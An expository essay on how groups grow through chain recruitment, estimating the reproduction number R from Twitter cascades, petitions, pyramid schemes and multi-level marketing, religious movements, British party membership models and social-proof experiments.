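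Suppose such a study starts with eight people and stops at 400 interviews. The average number of recruits per member is 0.98, which again cannot be used to estimate R. An R of 0.9 would turn eight people into only 80 on average, so a study that reliably reaches 400 must have an R very near one or above it. That is plausible when the study pays both the person who recruits and the person recruited, and asks only for an interview. Such studies are much weaker evidence about groups that cannot pay their members to recruit, and the researchers themselves end the growth when they have enough data.

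### Large audiences and long chains on Twitter

Each of these studies follows one campaign or a handful. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, 2015) examined nearly every link to a popular news, video, picture or petition site that people posted on Twitter over twelve months in 2011 and 2012. They traced each post to an account the poster followed that had shared the same item. They estimate that they identified the right source about 95% of the time. This gave them roughly a billion cascades.

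The average cascade had 1.3 members, so ten original posts led to about three reposts. About 99% of all posts were either originals or came one step after an original, in line with the six smaller datasets that Messy Matters summarises. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. A researcher who followed a few hundred items would probably have seen no large cascades.

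Large cascades can come about in two ways. A celebrity with millions of followers may post a video that thousands of them repost, or the video may pass through many small circles of friends. To tell the two apart, Goel and colleagues define structural virality as the average number of steps between two members of a cascade, taken over all pairs:

structural virality = (sum of the distances between all ordered pairs) / (n(n − 1))

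Here n is the number of members. If 99 people repost one celebrity, any two reposters are two steps apart, and the structural virality is 1.98. In a chain of 100 people who each pass something to the next, it is about 34.

Larger cascades had little or no more structural virality than smaller ones, though it would rise with size if large cascades usually grew through long chains. The correlation between the two was essentially zero for pictures and videos, 0.04 for petitions and 0.2 for news. Even among pictures and videos with more than 10,000 posts, the median structural virality was below 3, barely above that of a pure broadcast. Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast. A recruiter who wants to reach many people on such a platform therefore gains more from one person with a huge following than from many keen recruits with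 ordinary followings.

For example, the petition that began with the Columbine father reached 54,000 people, but a single mass email accounted for over 40% of them. The father passed the petition to 29 "friends", one of which was the campaign group StopTheNRA, and the group sent it to its mailing list. That email is the first generation of 22,582 in the table. Someone who traced the cascade back to the father could miss the email and think the petition had spread only from friend to friend. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) lists ten contests that followed the balloon challenge, and for three of them it draws the similar lesson that social media needs mass media.

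Petitions spread further from person to person than any other kind of content in the Twitter data, with a median structural virality between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because few accounts with very large audiences post them. A cause that such accounts avoid may have to rely on spreading from person to person, but petitions were also by far the rarest kind of content.

The shape of a growth curve does not show whether people joined through existing members or through a broadcast. In a sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 members, the one closest to a pure broadcast and the one with the longest chains had almost indistinguishable curves. A group that grows rapidly and then levels off may have grown because its members recruited others or because a television programme mentioned it.

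### What the counts leave out

Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues warn in *Limits of social mobilization* (2013) that selection bias may have inflated expectations of what social mobilisation can do. About 4,000 teams entered the balloon challenge, 50 to 100 of them seriously, and the best-known figures come from the winner. Pickard and colleagues cite a study of online petitions in which over 90% of people had exactly one successor. Other researchers attribute this pattern to the study having observed only very large cascades.

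An experiment by the advertising agency JWT shows how much the measured R depends on which case is chosen. The agency bought all the advertising space on the Huffington Post, a news site, for one week and showed seven advertisements that readers could share. Watts and colleagues used the shortcut to calculate R for each. The median was 0.70, but one advertisement reached 0.97 and received three quarters of all the extra views. An article about only that advertisement would have described a near-epidemic, even though its 0.97 includes views from free publicity as well as from sharing.

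Other errors make R look too low. Tracked links miss people who were recruited in conversation. If someone hears about Climate CoLab from a friend at dinner and looks it up at home, they are counted as having joined independently. Suppose 300 of a group's 1,000 members joined through a tracked link, and 200 others joined because a member talked to them. The recorded average is 0.3 recruits per member, but the true average is 0.5. Stopping the count early also makes R look too low, because it misses the people whom slow recruiters bring in later. In the newsletter experiment, people forwarded the message after 1.5 days on average, but some took as long as 69 days.

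These omissions could not plausibly lift the newsletter's figure above one, since the tracking would have had to miss three recruits for every one it recorded. The Katrina appeal is less certain, because one missed recruit for every three recorded would have brought the second generation up to the size of the first. The Twitter average is also low partly because it includes many posts that nobody was trying to spread. It describes a typical post, and a determined recruiter with a message tested on thousands of people might do better. All of these data are fairly old, and the most recent collection ended in 2017.

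### Signing a petition and joining a cause

The number of recruits falls steeply as organisers ask for more. Signing a petition takes at most a minute and is all the organiser asks, whereas membership of a church or party requires far more. Of the 36,000 people who clicked on a Climate CoLab link, 351 (about 1%) became members, and 57 of those members (16%) helped to write a proposal. Which figure counts as the number of recruits depends on whether the contest was meant to attract members or ideas.

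People who never join can still pass the message on. At Climate CoLab, anyone with an email address could create a referral link, and more than 1,000 people did, about three times as many as became members. Non-members may connect one recruit to the next, and a count of members alone would miss them.

Causes also divide people, unlike a search for balloons. Rutherford and colleagues used data on Facebook friendships between counties to simulate a campaign to get voters in all fifty US states to contact their representatives. The campaign started with 1,000 Democrats in Massachusetts, and the researchers varied how often an invitation failed because the two people supported different parties. The more often invitations failed for this reason, the less often the campaign reached every state. Wyoming, a Republican state with a small population, was the hardest to reach. Because the simulation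 assumes that party differences block recruitment, it cannot show how strong the effect is in reality.

R need not be lower for demanding causes than for petitions. The success rate per approach is surely lower, but members of a group have much longer to try. In the newsletter experiment, by contrast, 97% of those who forwarded the message did so on only one occasion. Someone who asks ten friends once to sign a petition, with a success rate of 7.5%, brings in 0.75 people on average. A church member who invites one person a month for five years, with a success rate of 1.25%, also brings in 0.75.

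## Chains held together by payment: pyramid schemes and multi-level marketing

Members of a group can recruit others for years, but most need a reason to keep trying, and some companies give them one by paying them. In multi-level marketing, a company sells its products through people it doesn't employ and relies on them to find more sellers. A seller's "downline" consists of their recruits, the people those recruits bring in, and so on. Sellers can make money by reselling products for more than they paid and by earning commissions on what their downline buys.

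A pyramid scheme pays people primarily for enrolling others and sometimes has no product. Perhaps the best-known type is the chain letter, which Smythe describes in *Pyramid schemes*. Suppose a letter lists ten names and costs $20, of which $10 goes to the seller and $10 to the person at the top of the list. The buyer removes the top name, adds his own at the bottom and sells the letter to two other people, recovering his $20. If everyone after him does the same, his name eventually reaches the top of 1,024 letters and he receives another $10,240.

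### The legal test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, identifies pyramid schemes with a test from its 1975 decision against Koscot, a cosmetics company. In a pyramid scheme, participants pay the company for the right to sell a product and for the right to earn rewards for recruiting that are unrelated to sales to the product's ultimate users. A company can meet this definition even if it sells good products to many outside customers. According to the FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing*, no fixed percentage of outside sales makes a company legal. Investigators look at how the business works in practice, including whether sellers must recruit to reach the best rewards and whether they buy inventory just to qualify for them.

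Lawyers dispute how broadly the test applies. In *FTC Staff Doubles Down on Rejected Koscot Standard for Pyramiding Claims*, the law firm Kelley Drye accuses FTC staff of holding on to an interpretation that a federal judge had rejected. But both legal and illegal businesses can pay for chain recruitment, and the payments affect R in the same way.

### How commissions act on R

Suppose joining a scheme costs $500, and members receive $150 for each person they recruit and $75 for each person those people recruit. A member who recruits three people gets $450 and is still $50 short. If each of the three then recruits one person, she gets another $225 and is $175 ahead.

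The joining fee should raise the share of recruits who recruit others, because this member loses $500 if she does nothing, while someone who doesn't forward an email loses nothing. The commissions should raise the number of people she approaches, because each extra recruit earns her more money. Like the balloon team's payments, the second-level commission gives her a reason to train her recruits instead of treating them as competitors. According to Smythe, members of a scheme called the 8-Ball model receive nothing until their downline has filled three levels, so they have to help people they didn't recruit themselves.

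Multi-level companies also use ranks to keep people recruiting. Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, explain that sellers earn better commissions as they rise through ranks with names like "gold" and "diamond". At some companies, sellers must meet their rank's targets every pay period or drop to a lower rank.

Payment could raise or lower the success rate. The fee puts some people off, and friends may distrust a recruiter who profits from them, but the prospect of an income attracts others.

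Herbalife, which sells nutritional supplements, used an example of such an income in its starter kit for new sellers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes the seller in this example as buying over $1,000 of products a month and recruiting two people who do the same. These two bring in twelve more over the next two levels, and the seller then earns $1,750 a month. But if everyone above the bottom level recruits two people, eight of the fifteen are at the bottom, where they spend over $1,000 a month and have no recruits to earn from.

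### If everyone recruited six people

The classic argument against pyramid schemes is that they would soon run out of people. If the founder and every recruit each recruit six people, the first three levels contain 6, 36 and 216 people. The eleventh would need 363 million, more than the population of the United States, and the thirteenth would need 13 billion, more than the population of the world. Whenever such a scheme stops, about five sixths of its members are in the lowest level and have recruited nobody.

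A scheme can run out of customers before it runs out of people to recruit. Hudson and colleagues cite the judge in the Koscot case, who found that the company's promotion implied 400,000 "beauty advisors" each earning over $8,000 a year in commissions. To pay them, Koscot would have needed retail sales of $8.6 billion a year, when all companies together sold $5.1 billion of such products.

Real schemes never follow the arithmetic of six, because it assumes that everyone recruits the same number of people and nobody leaves. The calculation shows that a promise made to every member cannot come true for all of them, but not that the scheme will collapse soon, or at all. If most people recruit nobody, the scheme may never get near the thirteenth level.

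### Gastwirth's model

In 1977 the statistician Joseph Gastwirth published a model that replaces these neat levels with random recruitment. It came out of a Connecticut court case about a scheme whose members bought "Golden Book of Values" dealerships and earned money by recruiting other dealers. In the model, people join one at a time, and each is equally likely to join under any existing member.

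Take the person who joins in place j of a scheme that ends with n members. When the scheme has i members, the chance that somebody else recruits the next one is (i − 1)/i. The chance that this person never recruits anyone is the product of these fractions from i = j to i = n − 1, in which almost everything cancels:

chance of recruiting nobody = (j − 1)/j × j/(j + 1) × … × (n − 2)/(n − 1) = (j − 1)/(n − 1)

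The chance of recruiting nobody rises in equal steps from zero for the founder to one for the last person to join, so on average half of all members recruit nobody. Smythe reports that in a large scheme the expected share who recruit at least r people is 2^(−r), so a quarter recruit two or more and an eighth three or more. If members need three recruits to make a profit, seven in eight lose money.

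The table shows how much depends on the order of joining in a scheme limited to 270 members.

| Place in the order of joining | Recruits nobody | Recruits two or more | Recruits three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27th | 10% | 68% | 41% |
| 135th | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| 243rd | 90% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

*The 135th member's chances of two or more and three or more recruits are from Smythe; the other figures follow from the same model.*

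Commissions on the whole downline increase the advantage of joining early. In a large scheme, someone who joins when it has reached a fraction θ of its final size ends up with an average downline of 1/θ − 1 people, which is 99 for a member who joins at the 1% mark and one for a member who joins halfway. *Two Probability Models of Pyramid or Chain Letter Schemes* (Gastwirth and Bhattacharya, 1984) stresses how strongly potential earnings depend on when a member joins. But unless the scheme has a fixed limit, newcomers can't know whether they are early, because that depends on how many people join after them.

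Everyone in the model is equally good at recruiting, so these differences come entirely from timing and luck. Differences in skill or effort would push the share who recruit nobody above one half. In the contest for a castle hotel, for instance, that share was 86%. A limit on recruits per person lowers it. In a chain letter that each buyer may sell only twice, Smythe puts the share who sell none at 38%.

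The model does not include time, so its results are the same whether the scheme reaches 270 members in a week or in ten years. We therefore cannot infer whether R is above one from the fact that half of a scheme's members recruit nobody.

### What sellers earn

Hudson and colleagues, who work for the FTC, examined income disclosure statements from 70 multi-level companies. Companies publish these statements to show what participants receive, and some companies encourage sellers to use them in recruiting. For 27 companies, the researchers could work out the share of participants who received nothing. It ranged from 3.6% to 90% and was over half at 17 of them. For 33 companies, they could estimate the share who received $1,000 or less in a year. It was more than half at 32 of them and at least 78% at 17.

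Some of these figures had to be calculated. One company reported an average income of $1,434 for "active" sellers and, less prominently, $834 for all sellers. If inactive sellers received nothing, 58% of sellers were active (834/1,434) and the other 42% had no income.

Most of the figures are before expenses, so they overstate what people gained, but some leave out profits from reselling products. They also don't measure recruitment directly, because sellers whose recruits buy too little may receive no commission. They therefore shouldn't be treated as a test of Gastwirth's model.

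In 64 of the 70 statements, companies linked success to qualities such as hard work or leadership, or to skill and effort in general. Hudson and colleagues found no apparent basis for the claim that these qualities separate successful sellers from unsuccessful ones. A few rich sellers are poor evidence for the claim, because Gastwirth's model produces some very large downlines even among people of identical ability.

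### How a firm can last for decades

The best public figures on turnover come from the FTC's case against Herbalife. Between 2009 and 2013, about 242,000 people a year signed up as distributors in the United States and about 216,000 left. Nearly half of all distributors quit each year. The FTC took these numbers from the company's own data, but they were part of an accusation that never went to trial.

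When membership changes slowly, the number of people who join for each one who leaves is a rough estimate of R. If all the newcomers joined through existing distributors, Herbalife's R was 242,000/216,000, or about 1.1, which is higher than for any of the tracked email campaigns. But membership grew by only about 26,000 a year, or 5%, and at that rate it would take about 14 years to double. The company's Spanish-language recruiting booklet from the same period described three rounds of recruiting in which each person brings in three more.

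Any group that recruits only through its members and stays the same size has an R of one by definition, but this doesn't explain why a company's R would settle there. One explanation comes from the model of radicalization, in which recruitment shrinks the pool of potential recruits until each member recruits only one replacement. The pool also refills, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notebook *Multi-Level Marketing* that a pyramid scheme could last indefinitely if it grew no faster than the supply of people willing to join, with young members replacing those who die or find other jobs. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, and Herbalife's annual intake was equivalent to about 6% of that number. Shalizi also suggests that such firms may be heading for collapse too slowly for anyone to notice.

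A company can also make up for losses in one country by growing in another, so a nearly constant total may include some regions where recruitment is growing and others where it is shrinking. Herbalife's *Sales Leaders Requalification and Retention* (2026) counts only sales leaders, who are distributors above a certain rank. It gives 599,000 of them outside China at the end of February 2026, up 3% from 580,600 a year earlier, even though 158,000 failed to requalify. The Asia-Pacific region gained 18,800, slightly more than the whole increase, while Europe, the Middle East and Africa together lost 5,400.

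Companies whose R stayed well below one have mostly disappeared. Because of this selection effect, those that have lasted for decades provide little evidence of what payment achieves in a typical new scheme.

### The Herbalife settlement

The FTC accused Herbalife of misleading people about their likely earnings and of rewarding recruitment instead of sales to real customers. In 2016 Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million and change its American business. Nutritional Outlook's *Herbalife Agrees to $200 Million FTC Settlement* notes that the FTC did not classify the company as a pyramid scheme when announcing the deal.

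Under the order that the FTC (2016) obtained, at least two thirds of distributors' rewards had to come from verified retail sales, and no more than one third from what other distributors bought for their own use. If retail sales came to $1 million and distributors' eligible personal purchases to $3 million, only $1.5 million would count towards rewards. The company also had to reduce rewards if less than 80% of its sales went to genuine users. The FTC explained that people who joined just to buy at a discount would be in a separate category and could neither sell products nor earn rewards.

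### Do most members just want the discount?

The separate category reflects the industry's main reply to its critics, which is that low incomes and failure to recruit are not signs of a problem if many people join to buy products cheaply or earn a little extra. The Direct Selling Association, its trade body, counted 14.6 million participants in the United States in 2022 and described 7.9 million of them as discount buyers. It has also acknowledged that most sellers earn little. Ramirez (2016), then head of the FTC, recalled that the association had cited a 2002 survey in which the median seller had a gross income of about $2,400 a year.

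Some evidence supports this reply. In a 2018 survey that Hudson and colleagues cite, 7.7% of American adults, about 19 million people, had ever taken part in multi-level marketing. If 14.6 million were taking part in 2022 alone, and many leave each year, the number who had ever taken part should be much larger than 19 million. One explanation is that many people who sign up think of themselves as customers. Another is that the industry counts people once for each company they join.

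Other evidence suggests otherwise. Hudson and colleagues note that a further 33.1 million people had joined as "preferred customers", and they question why someone who only wanted a discount would sign up as a participant instead. People who like a product should keep buying it, but the FTC says most Herbalife distributors stopped ordering within a year. However, people often give up on diet products wherever they buy them.

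The clearest test comes from BurnLounge, whose sellers bought packages of websites and music merchandise. BurnLounge argued that the sellers wanted the merchandise. The FTC reports that monthly sales fell by almost 98% after a court ordered the company to separate the packages from the chance to earn money. Evidently, almost all the buyers had been paying for the prospect of an income. This was one company, which the courts found to be a pyramid scheme, so the drop may be much smaller at others.

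Customer surveys can make distributors look like a smaller share of buyers than they are. Gelman (2013), in *Is it really true that only 8% of people who buy Herbalife*, discusses a survey of about 2,000 people in which few Herbalife customers appeared to be distributors. He warns that surveys overestimate rare behaviour. For example, 4% to 10% of Americans told interviewers that they were paying members of the National Rifle Association, when the true figure was about 1.5%. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 2,000 had bought a product, and another 40 wrongly said they had. Two thirds of the recorded customers would not have bought it, and hardly any of those would say they were distributors.

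The industry is probably right that many members never meant to build a business, but BurnLounge shows that we can't rely on a company's word for how many. The dispute makes little difference to R. If 6.7 million of the 14.6 million participants are building businesses and do all the recruiting, each of them must bring in about 2.2 people to keep the total steady. If both kinds of member leave at the same rate, one of those 2.2 will be another business builder, so R is still one when we count only the people who recruit.

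### What money can and cannot do to R

Payment can give people a reason to recruit for months or years, and Herbalife's figures suggest that an R slightly above one is possible on a large scale. But a scheme without outside customers can pay out no more than its participants pay in, so the average participant cannot profit, whatever R is. A higher R makes the scheme bigger and puts a larger share of members in the newest generation, who have paid but recruited nobody. After many generations, that share approaches half when R is two and five sixths when R is six.

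These losses eventually reduce R. People who lose money tend to leave, and the sooner they do, the fewer people they recruit. Sales to outsiders can bring in new money, but at Herbalife they seem to have earned most sellers little. The FTC estimated the retail profits of higher-ranking distributors on the generous assumption that they sold three quarters of their stock at full price. Even on that assumption, half of them made less than $5 a month, and half of that group lost money.

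A sponsor can avoid the problem by paying recruiters from outside funds, as the balloon team did with its prize money. The sponsor then has to pay for every recruit, and at $50 each, a million recruits cost $50 million. If R stays above one, each generation costs more than the last, and recruitment can continue only until the sponsor runs out of money.

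## Chains built on personal ties: religions and political movements

Churches and political parties rarely pay members to recruit, but many members do it because they want the people close to them to share their beliefs. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton reviews decades of research and writes that if the social sciences have anything close to a law, it is that successful religious groups recruit through social ties.

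In a 1965 study of the Unification Church, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark found that people who joined tended to have more ties to members than to non-members. Stark later described conversion as bringing one's religious behaviour into line with that of friends and family. A potential convert to a strange religion risks losing friends outside it by joining and friends inside it by refusing. The balance between these risks may matter more than the teachings, which many converts learn properly only after they have joined.

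In 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson studied how religious and political movements found their members. According to the blog post *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), every group they studied except the Hare Krishnas recruited more than half of its members through relatives and friends, and several recruited over 90% that way. The Hare Krishnas required members to cut their ties with outsiders, so they had to approach strangers in public places.

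These percentages describe people who joined, so they don't show how much a personal tie improves the odds of joining. If nine in ten of the people members approach are friends, nine in ten recruits will be friends even if strangers are just as easy to persuade. The pattern also has exceptions. Everton cites a study of China's illegal house churches which found that many recruits came from outside members' networks, although other researchers report that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first met the religion through someone they knew. Lewis (2014) argues in *Sects & Stats* that the main routes into a movement change as it ages, which researchers miss if they study it at only one point in time.

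### Cold calls and meetings in a friend's home

Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) had figures on Mormon missionaries' failures as well as their conversions, so their success rates could be compared. According to Everton (2013), the figures covered all the missionaries working in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. The missionaries converted 0.1% of the people they contacted by going door to door, 7% or 8% of those referred by a member, and close to 50% of those they met in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

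Friendship explains only part of the 500-fold difference between the first and last figures, because members also choose whom to invite and when. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, says that missionaries often get involved only after friends or relatives have got someone seriously interested. The 50% is therefore the success rate of the final step, and it leaves out everyone who lost interest earlier or whom no member thought of inviting.

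Membership figures suggest that such meetings are rare. The church grew from 7.76 million members in 1990 to 9.44 million in 1995, a gain of about 336,000 a year, or one for every 26 existing members. That gain includes children born into the church, but deaths and departures are subtracted from it, so the number of converts could have been higher. Still, if most members had arranged even one meeting a year and half of those meetings had succeeded, the church would have grown many times faster.

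### Forty per cent a decade

Stark's best-known calculation concerns early Christianity. In his 1996 book *The Rise of Christianity*, he assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. After t years the total would be

1,000 × 1.4^(t/10)

The number doubles roughly every 21 years (10 × ln 2/ln 1.4). It reaches about 7,500 in the year 100, 218,000 in 200 and 6.3 million in 300. The religion gains 40 people a year in the first decade and 180,000 a year in the last, although its percentage growth rate stays the same. This growth doesn't require mass conversions, and hardly anyone outside the movement would have noticed it for the first few generations.

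Growth can be this slow even when R is well above 1, because each generation takes decades. Growth of 40% a decade is about 3.4% a year. If members stay for 30 years on average, about 3.3% die or leave each year, so the group must add about 6.7% a year, or one newcomer for every 15 members. Over 30 years, each member brings in about two people, counting children, so R is about 2.

Historians have objected to the starting figure because nobody counted the first Christians. The Acts of the Apostles reports 3,000 baptisms on a single day, which Stark did not take literally, while others start from a few dozen followers. Changing the starting figure affects the calculation fairly little, as long as the religion still reaches 6.3 million followers in the year 300.

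| Christians in the year 40 | Growth needed per decade | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 40% | 21 years |
| 5,000 | 32% | 25 years |

The final figure is also an estimate, and Stark chose the rate to fit it, so the calculation shows only that steady growth could have been enough. The historian Bart Ehrman has argued that growth was much faster in the first decades than later. A rate of 40% a decade could not have lasted another century, because it would have produced 182 million Christians, about three times the usual estimates of the Roman Empire's whole population.

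The Mormon church kept detailed records from the start, so its growth is easier to check. From 1900 to 1995 it grew by an average of 45% a decade, close to Stark's rate for the early Christians, though the rate ranged from 27% in the 1920s to 73% in the 1960s. Births accounted for part of the growth, since Mormons have larger families than their neighbours. Stark notes that the Amish have attracted no converts for centuries and still grow, through births alone.

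The Mormon church owed its growth in the 1840s to a new pool of potential recruits in Britain, where a handful of missionaries from across the Atlantic had begun preaching in 1837. Membership tripled between 1840 and 1850, from 16,865 to 51,839, but without British converts it would have fallen from 12,948 to 11,655. Stark attributes the missionaries' success to poverty in the industrial cities, resentment of the established churches and the prospect of emigrating to America.

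### How few workshop guests joined

In the 1970s and 1980s, many people believed that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits at residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker surveyed its British followers in 1978 and 1979. The archive BRIN lists her sample as 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to.

Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that 90% of workshop guests did not join and that most of those who did left within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10% of the guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain why people belonged to the church.

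At these rates, the church needed 25 guests for each member who was still there after two years. A member who stayed for two years and recruited only through workshops would have needed to bring ten guests to gain one replacement. The guests had already volunteered for a two-day event, so the share of people who joined after a first conversation with a member must have been far below 10%.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* followed people through a 21-day sequence of workshops and found similar numbers, with 71% dropping out after the first two days and 9% joining. Joiners and late dropouts accepted the church's creed to the same degree and felt equally close to the group, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it. This fits Lofland and Stark's account, but it also means the church was gaining people who had relatively few friends to bring in after them, the reverse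 of the pattern in infections.

### Recruiters whose zeal fades

Converts may also stop recruiting long before they stop believing. The mathematician John Hayward built models of church growth around "enthusiasts", a subset of recent converts who do all the recruiting. After a while they lose their enthusiasm and become ordinary members. Jeffs, Hayward and colleagues (2015), in *Activist Model of Political Party Growth*, adapted the idea to British parties. In the simplest version, everyone is a non-member (S), an activist (A) or an inactive member (M), and

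dS/dt = −(C/τ)·(S/N)·A

dA/dt = (C/τ)·(S/N)·A − A/τ

dM/dt = A/τ

N is the whole adult population, τ is the average time an activist stays active, and C is the number of people an activist would recruit in that time if everyone else were still a non-member. In the first equation, activists turn non-members into members. In the second, each recruit becomes an activist and existing activists tire. In the third, the tired activists become inactive members.

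The number of activists rises only while C·S/N, which is R at a given moment, is greater than one. Growth therefore slows as the share of non-members (S/N) falls, as it does in the model of radicalization. Inactive members don't recruit, so a party of a million people with few active recruiters can be close to its peak.

This version failed a check against reality. To match the growth of the Labour Party after 1947, when its members were canvassing from door to door, activists had to give up within weeks and make up less than 1% of the party. Other estimates put the active share at 30% to 40%. Jeffs and colleagues therefore separated recruiting activists from the rest, citing a Danish study in which only 10% of activists spent more than five hours a month on recruitment and electoral work. They also assumed that only people who already voted for the party would consider joining. For the recruiting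 activists (I), the equation becomes

dI/dt = g·(C/τ)·(S/N)·I − I/τ

S now includes only sympathisers outside the party, τ is the average time spent recruiting, and g is the share of new members who become recruiters. R is now g·C·S/N. For Labour in 1947, g was 0.5, C was 5.95, and 34.3% of the electorate were sympathisers who had not joined. On average, each recruiter won about two people, one of whom became a recruiter, so R was about 1.02.

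With R so close to one, the growth spurt can end while most of the pool has yet to join. Once 2% of the sympathisers have joined, R falls to one and the number of recruiters starts to shrink. The remaining recruiters bring in roughly another 2% before they give up. Labour actually grew from 608,000 members in 1947 to a peak of 1,015,000 in 1952, which was 8.5% of the number who had voted for it in 1945.

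The model has a second, lower threshold for survival. Members who lapse return to the pool and can join again, so a party persists as long as R would exceed one if every sympathiser were outside the party. Jeffs and colleagues conclude that British parties go through repeated spurts and declines without dying out.

Jeffs and colleagues also conclude that their results strongly support the comparison with epidemics, but the data are too limited for so strong a conclusion. They fitted three parameters to six years of membership figures and set the others by assumption. The fitted values imply that the post-war campaign began with 139 recruiters, each of whom recruited for about five days. They explain this short period as many short bursts of recruiting added together. But R and the recruiting time can compensate for each other, because an R barely above one still gives rapid growth if generations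 are short enough. An R only 2% lower would have meant no spurt. And as the Twitter data showed, a growth curve can't show whether people joined through members or through a broadcast.

### Party membership after the surge

Labour had another surge in the 1990s, when its leaders set out to rebuild the party before a general election. Membership rose from 266,000 in 1993 to 405,000 in 1997, the year Labour won, but fell to 198,000 by 2004. The fitted R at the start of this surge was even closer to one, at about 1.006. With its parameters held constant, the model wrongly predicted that the party would start growing again in the early 2000s. Jeffs and colleagues could reproduce the decline only by assuming that more members left and recruiters became less effective after the election.

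In a more recent case, the Scottish National Party (SNP) grew from 9,500 members in 2003 to 25,200 in 2013, and the model indicated that this growth had finished. After Scotland voted against independence in September 2014, the party doubled within days, and by late November it had 92,200 members. By its own count, the party reached about 125,000 in 2018 and had shrunk to about 72,000 by early 2023.

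If existing members had personally recruited all the newcomers of autumn 2014, each would have had to bring in an average of 2.7 people in about nine weeks. Jeffs and colleagues think it more likely that sympathies had shifted during the long referendum campaign and that the result prompted people to act on them. Conversations with friends may have contributed to that shift. But the referendum result determined when people joined, and chain recruitment alone cannot explain such a jump.

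### A high success rate, but few people to try

Personal ties raise one factor in R, the share of people approached who convert, but limit another, the number of people each recruiter can approach. At the Mormon rates, a missionary who knocks on 20 doors a week will reach 1,000 in a year and convert one person. A member who brings two friends a year to a meeting at home will also convert one. The missionary can keep doing this for decades in a large city. But if the member has ten friends who would accept such an invitation, she will run out after five years, and sooner if her converts know the same people.

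To keep growing, a movement therefore needs converts who know people the existing members don't. *The Basis of Mormon Success* gives an early example. In 1830, missionaries converted a preacher in Ohio, Sidney Rigdon, who then brought in more than a hundred members of his congregation. The church had only 280 members at the end of that year. According to *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, a movement that recruits isolated people grows very slowly, because its converts rarely connect it to anyone else and often lack the social skills to make new friends.

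Yet friends outside the group also make members more likely to leave. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) calls this a trade-off between recruitment and retention. Stark and Bainbridge saw the effect of personal ties on retention in a small group that expected the end of the world, where only 14% of the leaders' relatives left, compared with two thirds of members who had no relatives in the group. If a member with twice as many outside friends recruits twice as many people a year but stays for half as long, R is unchanged. But recruiting can also strengthen commitment. Stark argues that Mormon missionaries who win converts feel obliged to stay faithful, because leaving would betray the people they brought in.

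A group can escape the trade-off if its members keep making new friends. *Recruitment dynamics in adaptive social networks* (Shkarayev, Schwartz and Shaw, 2011) models a society in which people are open to recruitment only at certain times and recruiters can swap a closed contact for an open one. If people become open often, the movement spreads once the recruitment rate is high enough, but if they rarely do, no rate is high enough unless recruiters also change their contacts. In a simulation where people had about ten contacts each, very persuasive recruiters needed to replace only about one in ten of their closed contacts over a lifetime. But the model assumes that recruiters can replace a contact instantly and without effort, whereas a friendship close enough to change someone's religion can take years to form.

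## Social proof: how visible adherents change the chance of joining

Members who recruit their friends eventually run out of friends to ask, but they can also influence strangers without speaking to them, through social proof, the pull of seeing others take part. For example, a man might walk past a hall, see forty people singing and decide to join the choir. Nobody asked him to, so a record of who recruited whom would list him as having joined independently.

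Popularity can also bring in recruits just by making a group easier to find. In March 2012 the British government's petition website began listing on its homepage the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. *How digital design shapes political participation* uses this change as a natural experiment. A listed petition might gain signatures through social proof, which raises the success rate per contact because visitors see that the petition is popular, or through extra visibility, which adds contacts because more visitors see it.

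### Evidence and approval

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' opinions as evidence about reality, from normative influence, where they want to meet others' expectations (Song, Tan and colleagues, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, 2024). Tourists who choose a full restaurant are treating its diners as evidence that it is good. A teenager who goes to a protest because her classmates are going may care more about their approval.

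The number of people who have joined a group is weaker evidence that it is worth joining if some of them copied others. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of being worth joining, and people who look into it judge correctly 60% of the time. If one person looks into it and joins, an observer should raise that chance to 60%. If three people look into it independently and all join, the chance is 77%. But if the second and third joined only because the first did, the chance is still 60%.

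Members' approval can sway a potential recruit even if the members didn't decide to join independently. Classmates who attend only because the others do can still resent someone who stays at home. But approval matters only to people who care what the members think, and it matters most when members can see who joins.

### Crowds, songs and signatures

In *Note on the drawing power of crowds of different size* (1969), Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz described an experiment in which groups of one to 15 people stopped on a busy New York street and looked up at a sixth-floor window for a minute. When one person did this, 42% of passers-by looked up and 4% stopped. When 15 did, 86% looked up and 40% stopped. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the experiment to illustrate the general finding that each extra member of a majority increases conformity less than the one before.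 Research on real crowds cited in *Flexible use of quorum and numerosity principles* suggests that people reliably follow the gaze of about ten others, and that more than ten make little difference.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) studied how seeing other people's choices affected music downloads. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw no information about other visitors. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often people in their world had downloaded each song. The counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. One song that ranked 26th among people who saw no counts came first in one world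 and 40th in another. Because the songs were competing for the same listeners, the experiment is better evidence of which of several rival groups will grow than of whether more people will join a group at all.

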